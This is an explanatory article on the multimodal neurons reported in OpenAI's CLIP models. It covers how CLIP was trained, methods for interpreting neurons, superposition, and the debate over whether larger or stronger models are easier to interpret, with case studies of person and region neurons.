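# Multimodal neurons in CLIP as a test of whether larger models are more interpretable

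## CLIP, its neurons and how researchers read them

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. Given an image and a piece of text, a CLIP model scores how well the two fit together. In March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that single units inside these models, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain, respond to one subject in several different forms. One of them responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man and a picture of the written word "spider". The researchers named such units multimodal neurons.

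The discovery is relevant to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside a trained network. Training sets a network's millions of internal numbers automatically, so people have to make sense of them afterwards. Some of the researchers behind the CLIP study had suggested that this would get easier as models improved, because better models would have clearer and more human concepts. CLIP seemed to fit this prediction, but whether it does depends on what counts as easier to understand. A model can have more abstract concepts without having neurons that each stand for one thing, and its overall behaviour can be hard to follow even if its neurons are easy to interpret.

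### How OpenAI trained CLIP

Most image models before CLIP learned from photographs that people had sorted into fixed categories. The standard version of ImageNet, the best-known collection, has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, all common nouns. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on captions instead. They collected 400 million images from the internet, each with text that contained at least one of 500,000 search queries. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and the titles of its frequently searched articles. So the captions covered named people, places and fictional characters, which ImageNet's labels leave out.

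A CLIP model has an image half, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a text half, which turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both halves until an image and its caption get similar lists. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

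For a batch of three captioned photographs, for example, the model scores every photograph against every caption, which gives a 3-by-3 table. The correct pairs lie on the diagonal. The numbers here are invented.

| | "a dog on the beach" | "my new bicycle" | "the cat asleep again" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | **0.30** | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Photo of the bicycle | 0.12 | **0.28** | 0.08 |
| Photo of the cat | 0.20 | 0.06 | **0.22** |

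To turn a row into probabilities, the model multiplies each score by a scaling factor (about 14 at the start of training), raises *e* to each result and divides by the row's total. The cat photo's probabilities are then 54% for its own caption, 41% for the dog caption and 5% for the bicycle caption. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct caption, averaged over the rows. The model repeats the calculation down the columns to match each caption to a photograph, and the final loss is the mean of the two. For this table, it is 0.32. Random guessing among three options would give 1.10, and a perfect model would approach 0. Training then changes the weights in both halves of the model so that the diagonal scores rise and the others fall. In this example, the strongest push is to separate the cat photo from the dog caption.

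Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the real table has more than a billion cells. Hundreds of captions in a batch may mention dogs, so recognising a dog is often not enough to find the right one. It helps to recognise who is in the picture, where it was taken and what mood it conveys. The team had first tried training the model to predict captions word by word. This learned ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler method that predicted which words occur in a caption and ignored their order. Matching whole captions was four times more efficient than the simpler method.

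The same scoring lets a trained model do zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into categories without labelled examples. A user writes a short caption for each category and assigns each image to the category whose caption scores highest.

Early in the CLIP project, Radford and colleagues noticed that the models had begun to recognise written text. Nobody had set out to teach them this, but captions often repeat words that appear in the image. The ability is uneven. In one test, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of a network's internal values, to predict labels for sentences rendered as images. It reached 80.5% accuracy, about what a simple language model gets from the text itself. On handwritten digits, however, zero-shot CLIP reached 88.4%, worse than a basic classifier that works from raw pixels.

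Goh and colleagues studied only the image side of CLIP. They left out the text side because training forces the two sides to agree, so a match between a photograph and a typed caption would not have been surprising. When a neuron in their study responds to the word "spider", the input is a picture of the letters, and the text side is not involved.

### What a neuron is in an image network

The study focused on a mid-sized CLIP model called RN50x4. Its image side is a convolutional network, an enlarged version of the widely used ResNet-50 design. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies nearby values from the previous layer by learned weights and adds the results. The network then replaces any negative total with zero. Because the filter uses the same weights everywhere, its output is a map of where one pattern occurs.

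*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) calls a single position on an activation map a neuron and the whole map a channel. Goh and colleagues call the whole channel a neuron, and by that definition the last convolutional layer of RN50x4 has 2,560 neurons. Early layers of such networks mostly respond to edges and curves. The multimodal neurons come from the last convolutional layer, after which the model condenses everything into the 640 numbers that it compares with a caption.

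### Three ways to read a neuron

A neuron outputs only a number, so researchers have to infer what that number means from the inputs that raise it. Goh and colleagues used three kinds of evidence.

The simplest way to study a neuron is to look at its dataset examples, the real images that make it respond most strongly. Researchers run a large collection of images through the network, record the neuron's value for each one and look at those with the highest values. These examples can mislead because things often appear together in real images. If the top images all show dogs on grass, the neuron may be responding to the grass rather than the dogs.

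Feature visualization avoids this problem by building an image from random noise. The researcher computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's value, shifts the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Whatever ends up in the image is there because it raised the neuron's value, so the method provides causal evidence. Without constraints, it produces fine-grained static, so researchers add steps such as slightly moving, rotating or rescaling the image before each update. The result therefore depends partly on the constraints. Goh and colleagues also had trouble making the method work on the largest CLIP models, and could not explain why. This is some evidence against the idea that stronger models are easier to read, although the method may have failed for reasons unrelated to how clear the neurons are.

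For the third method, the team rendered English words as pictures, fed them to CLIP's image encoder and listed the words that activated each neuron most. This method makes sense only for a model that can recognize text in images.

All of this evidence comes from a neuron's strongest responses. For a few neurons, the team also sampled images at every level of response, including negative values that the network then sets to zero. A person sorted the images into categories without seeing how the neuron had responded. The plots show what share of strong responses involve the expected subject. They are much less informative about how often the subject appears without a strong response, because most images produce responses near zero and rare subjects are hard to find among them.

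### Neurons with several facets

A neuron may respond to images that look quite different but show the same subject. A dog-head detector responds to heads that face left, right or forward, and a grocery-store detector responds to both shop fronts and interiors. Researchers call these cases facets. Ordinary feature visualization handles facets badly because a single image either jumbles them together or shows only one.

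*Feature Visualization* gives an example from InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For one neuron, the method produced a picture with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several pictures at once, adding a term to the objective that pushed them to differ. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, but they all showed fur. Real images broadly confirmed that the neuron responded to fur, including one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog's coat.

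Multimodal neurons make the problem worse, because a face and a written name have no shape in common. Goh and colleagues therefore devised faceted feature visualization, which steers the image towards a chosen theme such as faces, text, logos or architecture. They collect images of the theme and train a linear probe on an earlier layer of the network to tell them apart from ordinary images. Then they adjust the pixels to maximise

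f(g(x)) + wᵀ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) )

where x is the image, g(x) the values in the earlier layer, f the rest of the network up to the chosen neuron, and w the probe's weights. The first term is the neuron's response. The second rewards values in the earlier layer that fit the theme, with each one weighted by how much it contributes to the neuron's response (the symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry). Without that weighting the pictures came out far worse.

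A picture steered with the face theme contains a face because the researcher asked for one. It can suggest which face or expression activates the neuron, but researchers need real images to tell whether the neuron responds to faces at all.

### The comparison with human neurons

Goh and colleagues took their framing from neuroscience. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The patients looked at pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. One unit in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", but not to other images of Catwoman. Another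 unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house.

Such responses were uncommon. Of 993 units, many of them mixtures of several cells, 132 responded to at least one picture, 51 responded consistently to different views of the same subject, and only eight responded to both an individual and that individual's name. Quian Quiroga and colleagues also warned against concluding that the brain keeps one neuron per concept. Some units responded to two people, and a session of about half an hour tested only a tiny part of what a person can recognise. Since the researchers found pictures that worked among so few, each responsive cell might also respond to pictures they had not tried.

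The CLIP researchers had no such limit on images, and the resemblance they found is that a neuron responds to photographs, drawings and the name of the same subject. They were wary of taking the comparison further, and thought the term "concept neuron" would tempt people to read too much into these neurons. They preferred to compare them with topics in a language model, because the neurons also respond, though more weakly, to things associated with their main subject.

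"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" compares CLIP's Spider-Man neuron with a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people. The InceptionV1 neuron responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The Spider-Man neuron is clearly more abstract. But the two models differ in training data, task and architecture as well as size, so this comparison alone can't show that size caused the difference.

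### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

InceptionV1 also supplies the standard example of a neuron that doesn't fit a single label. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit, numbered 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Feature visualization produces a whole cat's head with whiskers and, separately, shiny car bodywork, which counts against the explanation that the neuron detects some shared feature, such as headlights that look like eyes. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. The Spider-Man neuron also has facets, but they belong to one subject. Any count of "clean" neurons depends on human judgement about where facets end and unrelated meanings begin.

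Polysemantic neurons make a network much harder to follow. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, their single connection stands for 25 possible relations that no one can inspect separately. They also found a clue to why such neurons form. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects cars and little else, and the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition. The general hypothesis is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across overlapping sets of neurons.

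Two neurons are enough to see how it works. Let their values go below zero, and give three concepts these patterns, which point to the corners of a triangle:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Guitar | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a concept, the next layer multiplies the two values by that concept's pattern, adds the products and sets negative totals to zero. An image with only a cat scores 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts. Setting the negative scores to zero makes the result exactly right. An image with a cat and a car scores 0.5 for each, which is correct but weaker. When all three are present, the patterns cancel and the next layer receives only zeros. The scheme therefore works well as long as the concepts rarely appear together, but it makes individual neurons hard to interpret. Neuron 2, for example, has no single meaning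 because it goes up for cars and down for guitars.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do learn arrangements like this triangle. The networks represented more input features than they had dimensions when the features were rare, but kept only the most important ones when the features were common. A model can therefore represent a concept without having a neuron dedicated to it. CLIP may represent San Francisco this way. OpenAI reported that the model often recognised photographs taken in the city, but the researchers searched for a San Francisco neuron and found none.

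In toy networks that Elhage and colleagues gave far more features than dimensions to represent them, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features learned, so the number of features per dimension stayed the same. Making these networks larger therefore did not reduce how much features shared neurons, even though more neurons were available.

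## The prediction that stronger models would have clearer concepts

Around 2017, Chris Olah, who later led OpenAI's interpretability team and worked on the CLIP study, drew a graph for a talk of how easy neural networks are to understand as they become stronger. Evan Hubinger published the graph in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) and summarized the reasoning behind it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks.) Hubinger warned that the essay was an interpretation of Olah's views, but Olah commented that it was "pretty accurate".

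The curve starts high because simple models are easy to understand. In a linear regression, for example, each coefficient shows how much one input counts. The curve then falls steeply for weak neural networks, which Olah thought had "confused" abstractions. It rises as networks get stronger and peaks around human-level performance, where Olah expected "crisp" abstractions that people would recognise as their own. Beyond that, it falls again as models adopt concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien.

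Olah attributed the dip to limited capacity. A weak network can't express the concept its task calls for, so it uses substitutes that only partly match that concept. Convolutional networks, for instance, often recognise a dog facing either way by detecting left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combining the two. A network without the neurons or layers to do this might rely on a mixture of brown texture, dark round spots and grass. That mixture sometimes works, but it is harder to describe and reason about than "dog".

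The final fall in the curve has a different cause. A superhuman model could represent human concepts but could do better with others. A commenter asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any person, would be on the curve. Olah could only speculate, but he hoped that people could understand its abstractions with effort, and he expected the effort to grow as models moved further past human ability. Hubinger suspected that this part of the curve reflected the limits of unaided humans, and that interpretability might level off or keep rising if AI systems helped them.

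### Better networks and bigger networks

The main evidence in Hubinger's essay is that Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate one. Olah and other researchers had already chosen InceptionV1 for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", and they were still trying to find out why. "Unusually" fits the prediction poorly, because more accurate classifiers existed by 2018. If concepts became steadily clearer as models got stronger, InceptionV1 should not have stood out.

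A more systematic comparison from the same period supports the trend. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to objects, parts, materials, colours and other concepts. For each unit, they took the places where it responded most strongly (the top 0.5%) and measured how well these overlapped with each marked concept. A unit counted as a detector if the overlap was more than 4% of their combined area. They scored a layer by the number of different concepts its units detected. The ranking on the project's MIT CSAIL website puts ResNet first, followed by VGG, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. This agrees with Olah's impression, although the score favours layers with more units because they have more chances to match a concept.

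Neither comparison shows that making a network bigger makes its neurons clearer. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) reported in *Going deeper with convolutions* that InceptionV1 has 12 times fewer parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) than AlexNet. They trained it on data from the same ImageNet competition and credited most of the field's recent progress to new ideas and better architectures. If InceptionV1's neurons are clearer, that is probably because of its better design.

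Clarity also varies within a network. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes the images for InceptionV1's last convolutional layer as "mostly nonsensical collages" and finds that the neurons there no longer match particularly meaningful ideas. CLIP's multimodal neurons are in its last convolutional layer. The result of comparing InceptionV1 with CLIP could therefore depend on which layers a researcher picks.

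### Why the prediction mattered for larger models

By 2021 the prediction had become part of an argument about whether people could ever understand very large networks. Olah's team studied circuits, which are small groups of neurons and the weights that connect them. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. The largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters.

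One of Olah's two reasons why the method might still scale was that, although larger networks have more features and circuits to study, these often become "crisper and easier to understand". (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's head.) This claim is about model size, whereas the graph was about model strength. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether small models have to cram several concepts into the same neurons. Olah thought this was probably part of the explanation, along with small models' inability to build the right abstractions at all. He cited work by Jacob Hilton as the most rigorous evidence. But *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) varied the diversity of a game-playing model's training levels, not the model's size, and called its hypothesis "highly unproven".

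The other reason was that networks often contain many copies of a circuit that differ only in, say, the angle of the curve they detect, so a researcher who understands one copy largely understands the rest. In the team's work on curve detectors, this repetition made the circuit about 50 times simpler. But a model with 100 billion parameters is two million times larger than a 50,000-parameter circuit, so a 50-fold simplification still leaves a factor of 40,000. Olah said that scaling up the existing method was not the approach he would bet on most. He also hoped to find larger structures in networks, comparable to tissues in a body, that would help researchers decide which parts to study closely.

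### Familiar concepts can be hard to find

In a review posted under Hubinger's essay, Daniel Filan accepted that understanding networks would be useful but doubted that it was feasible for powerful ones. He argued that a network may use concepts that people easily understand but store them in a way that makes them hard to recover. For example, people understand each other's concepts well, but neuroscientists struggle to recover the details of those concepts from the brain's wiring and chemistry.

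Filan also thought the evidence about image classifiers was weak. Researchers could see that a neuron seemed to match a human concept, but they could not reason about that concept with confidence without knowing how the network built it. When they searched a wide enough space for images that activate a neuron, they got bizarre, unrecognizable pictures. This objection is weaker than the comparison with the brain. Such synthetic images show that people can't predict a neuron's response to every possible input, but the neuron may still respond consistently to ordinary photographs.

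Filan used Go as a practical example. Players had learned a lot from strong Go programs' moves and their estimates of who was winning. As far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about the game by looking inside the programs, though he was unsure how hard anyone had tried. Olah's team had since explained parts of image classifiers by inspecting weights and neurons by hand, but Filan did not expect that to scale.

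Olah's own later work lends some support to this objection. When features share neurons, the weights between those neurons also link features that have no useful relation to each other. Researchers call these links interference weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes them as a central obstacle to moving from explaining one output to explaining the model more broadly. So even with a complete list of a model's concepts, researchers would still have to separate real connections from accidental ones.

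### Small language models are an exception

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, questioned the shape of the curve because of evidence from language models. In an exchange published in *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* (2022), Nanda pointed out that transformers, the networks behind modern language models, are easier to interpret when they have one layer than when they are large. Image networks had shown the opposite pattern, and tiny ones were very hard to interpret.

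The person who had written to Nanda suggested that the graph could accommodate this. One-layer transformers might belong with the simple models on the left, while the large language models of 2022 were still in the valley. Nanda replied that the curve was probably different for the two kinds of network. The graph also has no units for strength, so someone defending the prediction can place a model wherever its interpretability fits the curve. Unless someone says in advance where the valley ends, large models that are hard to interpret can't count against the prediction.

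Nanda had also found that a tiny network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) was very clean. He guessed that separate symbols such as words and numbers suit logical procedures, whereas an image network has to use many of its parameters to turn pixels into something meaningful. If so, small image networks are confusing because the first steps of vision are hard, and stronger models may not become clearer on other kinds of data. In an earlier comment on Hubinger's essay, Olah had acknowledged that it was reasonable to worry that his methods would fail on language models or on very large models. He added that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to understand vision models.

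### Olah's list of possible explanations

Olah eventually joined the 2022 discussion and asked people not to take the graph too seriously. It had always been a vague intuition, which might or might not be true. He did think that some models became harder to understand and then easier, and gave a series of examples:

- A model that recognises handwritten digits with no hidden layer is easy to understand. It computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit.
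- The same kind of model with a single hidden layer is very hard to understand.
- Large convolutional networks trained on digits or small photographs are perhaps slightly easier.
- AlexNet is noticeably easier, with quite a few neurons that people can interpret, and InceptionV1 is easier still.

Olah described these observations as neither rigorous nor systematic. The training data also differed, so the improvement could come from the data as easily as from the models. The digit models learned from a small, simple dataset, while AlexNet and InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet's varied photographs.

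Olah listed several possible explanations for the trend towards clearer concepts in stronger models. Besides the original idea that weak models have limited capacity, he suggested that they might be overfitted, which means that they have learned peculiarities of their training examples instead of general patterns. Stronger models might also happen to spread fewer features over shared neurons, which would reduce superposition. The trend might even be peculiar to vision models, or just to the ones Olah had studied. He suspected a mixture of causes, and some of them might interact. A feature that detects one memorised image is active for almost no other input, and Olah notes that such rare features are ideal for superposition. An overfitted network could therefore be hard to interpret because its memorised examples are spread across many neurons. Limited capacity could have a similar effect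 if a weak model's makeshift rules took up shared neurons.

Olah thought superposition was the main cause of difficulty in language models. The features of these models include particular people, street intersections and restaurants, many of which probably occur less than once in 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' neurons with the features found by sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features, and found that the neurons gave an equally sparse description. Individual neurons may therefore be more useful for describing language models than researchers had assumed, despite superposition, but the comparison did not test whether larger models are clearer.

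Olah did not apply his list of explanations to CLIP, but they imply different results for two experiments: training a larger CLIP on the same captioned images, and training a CLIP of the original size on far fewer images.

| Why weak models are hard to read | Larger CLIP, same data | Same CLIP, far less data |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Clearer neurons | Little change |
| Overfitting | No clearer, perhaps worse | Less clear |
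| Superposition | Clearer only if neurons increase faster than the concepts stored in them | Perhaps clearer, with fewer concepts to store |
| Overfitting that leads to superposition | Clearer only if the extra neurons relieve the crowding | Less clear, with memorised images spread over many neurons |
| Limited capacity that leads to superposition | Clearer neurons | Little change |
| A peculiarity of the vision models studied | No firm expectation | No firm expectation |

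The discovery of clear multimodal neurons in one CLIP model doesn't show which of these rows is right. CLIP is a strong model, which fits the capacity explanation, but it also learned from about 300 times as many images as ImageNet's standard training set, which fits the overfitting explanation. The discovery also fits superposition if common concepts get their own neurons and rarer ones share. Superposition is worth considering here because CLIP's captions contain names of the same kinds of people and places that Olah expected to cause trouble in language models.

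### Three meanings of "more interpretable"

Part of the disagreement arises because "more interpretable" can mean that a model's concepts are more abstract, that a larger share of its neurons respond to a single concept, or that the whole model takes less work to explain.

An abstract neuron, such as the Spider-Man neuron, groups inputs by what they mean instead of how they look. A clean neuron responds to only one thing. A neuron that detects horizontal edges can be clean without being abstract. A neuron that responded to both Spider-Man and Paris, each as a photograph, a drawing and a word, would be abstract but polysemantic. The capacity argument mainly concerns abstraction, and it implies cleaner neurons only if the model also gives its better concepts their own neurons.

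Bau and colleagues showed that researchers can't infer how clean a model's neurons are from its accuracy. They took the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet and replaced each with a random mixture of all of them. The next layer can reverse the mixing exactly, so the network can classify images just as well as before. But the mixed units detected 80% fewer distinct concepts, even though together they held the same information.

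The total work of interpreting a model depends on its size as well as the clarity of its parts. As an invented example, suppose a small network has 1,000 neurons, of which 60% are clear, and a large one has 10,000, of which 80% are clear. The large network has 2,000 unclear neurons, compared with 400 in the small one.

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 | 10,000 |
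| Share that are clean | 60% | 80% |
| Clean neurons | 600 | 8,000 |
| Unclear neurons | 400 | 2,000 |

A randomly chosen neuron is more likely to be interpretable in the large network than in the small one, but the large network has five times as many uninterpretable neurons. For the large network to have only 400, like the small one, 96% of its neurons would have to be interpretable.

The gap widens when researchers trace how neurons work together. Suppose every neuron in each network connects to every neuron in a second layer that has the same size and the same share of clean neurons. In the small network, 360,000 of the million connections join two clean neurons, and the other 640,000 involve at least one unclear neuron. In the large network, 64 million of the 100 million connections join two clean neurons. The share of connections that join two clean neurons has risen from 36% to 64%,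 but the number that involve an unclear neuron has grown 56-fold, to 36 million. Repeated circuits could offset this growth. A 50-fold simplification, like the one Olah reported for curve detectors, would reduce the 36 million to 720,000, which is still slightly more than the small network has without any simplification.

A commenter in the 2022 discussion made a related distinction: researchers may understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little, while they may understand a smaller fraction of a large model and still explain more abilities in total. In the invented example, both the understood part and the unexplained part grow, and which one matters depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to learn how vision works can use the 8,000 clean neurons and ignore the rest. However, Hubinger's essay puts auditing, the search for dangerous behaviour before a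 model's release, first among Olah's reasons for doing this research. An auditor has to worry about the 2,000 unclear neurons because the problem could be there.

Olah never expected a complete explanation of a network to be short. In Hubinger's account, he imagined translating a network into code that people could read, and thought the result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Gabriel Goh, who later led the CLIP study, explained that the code should be able to replace the original network with no loss of accuracy. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already reported that the tens of thousands of neuron positions in InceptionV1 were too much information to show a user, even though their meanings were unusually clear. In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah again said that understanding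 an entire network is very hard, and proposed starting with small portions and gradually extending them.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

To test whether size makes networks easier to interpret, researchers would need to train several versions of one architecture on the same task and images, varying only width or depth. They would also need to train each size several times to measure how much results vary by chance. A separate experiment would keep the architecture and size fixed and change the amount or variety of the data.

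Researchers should also interpret the neurons in the same way for every model. Dataset examples would work better than feature visualization, which had trouble with the largest CLIP models, as long as the examples for every network come from the same set of images. Researchers should choose neurons at random from comparable layers, since a few striking examples may not be typical, and the people judging the neurons should not know which network each one came from. The results should include the number of unclear neurons as well as the percentage that are clear, because a larger model may have a higher percentage of clear neurons and still leave an auditor with more unclear ones to explain.

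## Person, region and other concept neurons found in 2021

Goh and colleagues mostly catalogued what the neurons in CLIP's last convolutional layer respond to, and measured three of them closely: one for Donald Trump, one for part of Africa and one for mental illness. They did not compare networks under matched conditions, but their examples show what the concepts in a strong model look like in practice and how well Olah's word "crisp" describes them.

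### Families of neurons

The researchers studied neurons in four CLIP models, using feature visualizations, dataset examples and the rendered words that activated each neuron most. They chose each label after seeing hundreds of images that activated the neuron, then grouped similar neurons by hand into families.

| Family | What activates its neurons |
|---|---|
| Person | Photographs, caricatures and the written name of a public figure |
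| Region | Place names, local architecture, maps |
| Emotion | Facial expressions, body language, words such as "joy" |
| Religion | Symbols, buildings and texts of one religion |
| Personal traits | Signs of age or gender, moustaches |
| Fictional universe | Characters and symbols from, say, *Star Wars* |
| Brand | Logos and products of one company |
| Holiday | The name, decorations and customs of a festival |
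| Time | Signs of a time of day, a season, a year or an era |
| Art style | The way someone drew, rendered or photographed the image |
| Image features | Ordinary objects, but also watermarks |
| Counting | Several copies of the same person or thing |
| Colour | A colour, or words connected with it |
| Typographic | Strings of letters such as "-ing" |

There are also families for other abstract concepts and for polysemantic neurons. The published diagram contains a selection of neurons, so it shows which kinds exist but not how common each kind is.

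Even the simple-sounding neurons respond to several forms of their subject. A neuron for yellow responds to the colour and to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". A neuron for surprise responds to shocked faces, even when something covers most of the face, and to the written exclamation "OMG!". Others in the same family are much narrower, such as one that responds mostly to "duckface", the pout that people put on for selfies, and to peace signs.

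Neurons in this layer generally respond to meaning, but the typographic neurons are an exception. The "-ing" neuron's response depends roughly on how many letters would have to change to turn a string into "-ing". It still works with different font sizes and rotated text. Goh and colleagues suspected that such neurons help CLIP represent words it can't fully read, much as a child spells out an unfamiliar word.

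Many neurons also respond more weakly to related things. For example, a Barack Obama neuron responds to Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron responds to pictures of breakfast. Dataset examples hide much of this, so the researchers also looked at weaker responses in their three case studies.

### How the team labelled weaker responses

The team used a method that some of them had already applied to curve detectors. They took images from the same source as CLIP's training data and found the full range of the neuron's values, including negative ones. They divided this range into bands of equal width and drew a fixed number of images from each. Extreme values are so rare that the team had to check millions of images to fill the outermost bands.

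Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, labelled more than 1,500 images for the three neurons without knowing which band each came from. The categories were based on an initial look through the images, and the plots show each category's share of each band.

Hiding the bands stopped Cammarata from putting doubtful images in whichever category suited the neuron's label. It gave less protection against bias in the categories themselves, because he chose them with a hypothesis about the neuron in mind. Since he was the only labeller, we also can't tell from the plots whether someone else would have sorted the images the same way.

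A larger limitation is that the plots measure precision (the share of strongly activating images that show the subject) but not recall (the share of images of the subject that activate the neuron strongly). A neuron can therefore score well on the plots even if many images of its subject don't activate it strongly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection of a million images includes 1,000 of Trump. The Trump neuron responds very strongly to 100 images, 95 of which show Trump, and its activation is near zero on 900,000 images, 500 of which show Trump. Precision in the top band is 95%, but recall is only 9.5%. A labeller who draws 50 images from the band around zero has about a 3% chance of finding a picture of Trump, so the plot would look almost perfect even though the neuron missed half of all Trump pictures.

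To measure recall, researchers have to collect pictures of the subject and record how the neuron responds to each one. A representative collection is hard to find. Goh and colleagues used an image search, which favours clear and popular pictures.

### The Trump neuron

Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. OpenAI had collected the training data in 2019, during Trump's presidency. The researchers thought that data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too.

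The Trump neuron responds strongly to photographs of Trump in many settings, to effigies and caricatures of him in many styles, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. Cammarata labelled about 650 images to plot the neuron's responses. Of the images that produced a value more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. A standard deviation measures how much the neuron's values typically vary. If the values followed a bell curve, even a value six standard deviations above zero would occur only about once in a billion images. The neuron's values have a much longer tail, so a value of 30 standard deviations is rare but much more likely than a bell curve would predict.

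To see how the Trump neuron responds to other people, the researchers searched for photographs of 11 public figures, adding "giving a speech at a microphone" to each name. They removed photographs that didn't show the person's face clearly and compared the neuron's median response to each person. Because the scenes were similar, differences in setting could explain less of the result. Trump produced the strongest response. Close political associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated the neuron more weakly, and the researchers were struck by how well its responses matched their own sense of who is associated with Trump. They described a person neuron as a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak.

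Some images push the neuron's value below zero, including pictures of the musicians Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game *Fortnite*, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. The original sample had only four images in the category for black and gay rights, so the team searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each without first looking at the neuron's responses. Most of these images produced values roughly three to six standard deviations below zero. Specific symbols, such as rainbow flags and photographs of King, lowered the value more than general ones, such as a group of black teenagers with raised fists.

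These negative values help explain what the neuron has learned, but on their own they have no effect on CLIP's output because the network sets them to zero. A rainbow flag and a blank wall can therefore produce the same output from this neuron. In an image that also shows Trump's face, though, a flag might weaken the neuron's response to the face.

### People without a neuron of their own

CLIP also has neurons for several other people and characters. The Jesus neuron responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him and his written name, and its feature visualization shows a baby in the arms of the Virgin Mary. The Spider-Man neuron also responds to Peter Parker and to heroes and villains from decades of Spider-Man comics and films. The Hitler neuron responds to his face, Nazi symbols and historical documents, as well as to German food, which is only loosely related to him.

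Goh and colleagues note that the vast majority of people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, and that the model represents them with a combination of neurons, often for related subjects. For example, the Trump neuron responds weakly to Pence, and this contributes to how CLIP represents him. The researchers found no neuron for the actress Jennifer Aniston, but a neuron for the television series *Friends* responds to her. Chance plays some part in who gets a neuron. Appearing often in the training data seems to help, and so does provoking strong reactions, perhaps because those reactions influence what people write in captions.

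The Trump neuron also responds weakly to Pence. A researcher studying how CLIP recognises Trump can treat this response as a minor impurity. But the researcher needs it to explain how CLIP recognises Pence, along with weak responses from other neurons whose labels may not mention politics at all. A list of neuron labels therefore leaves out most of the people CLIP can recognise, even if every label is accurate.

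### Region neurons

Captions often depend on where a picture was taken, and CLIP has neurons for many parts of the world. A region neuron typically responds to the names of countries and cities, local architecture, clothing and wildlife, well-known public figures, and faces of the region's most common ethnicity. It also responds to its region on a world map, even an unlabeled one. The response is strongest near distinctive outlines, such as the Gulf of Carpentaria on Australia's north coast. Neurons for small areas, such as New York, may not respond to a world map.

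Arabic, Chinese or Japanese script also activates the matching region neuron, although the team found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. The script indicates where a picture probably comes from, so the neuron can respond to it even if the model can't read the words.

The regions range from the Northern Hemisphere, whose neuron responds to moose, bears and coniferous forests, to the West Coast of the United States. Researchers also find similar concepts when they look for features instead of single neurons. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports features for nationalities such as Irish and German.

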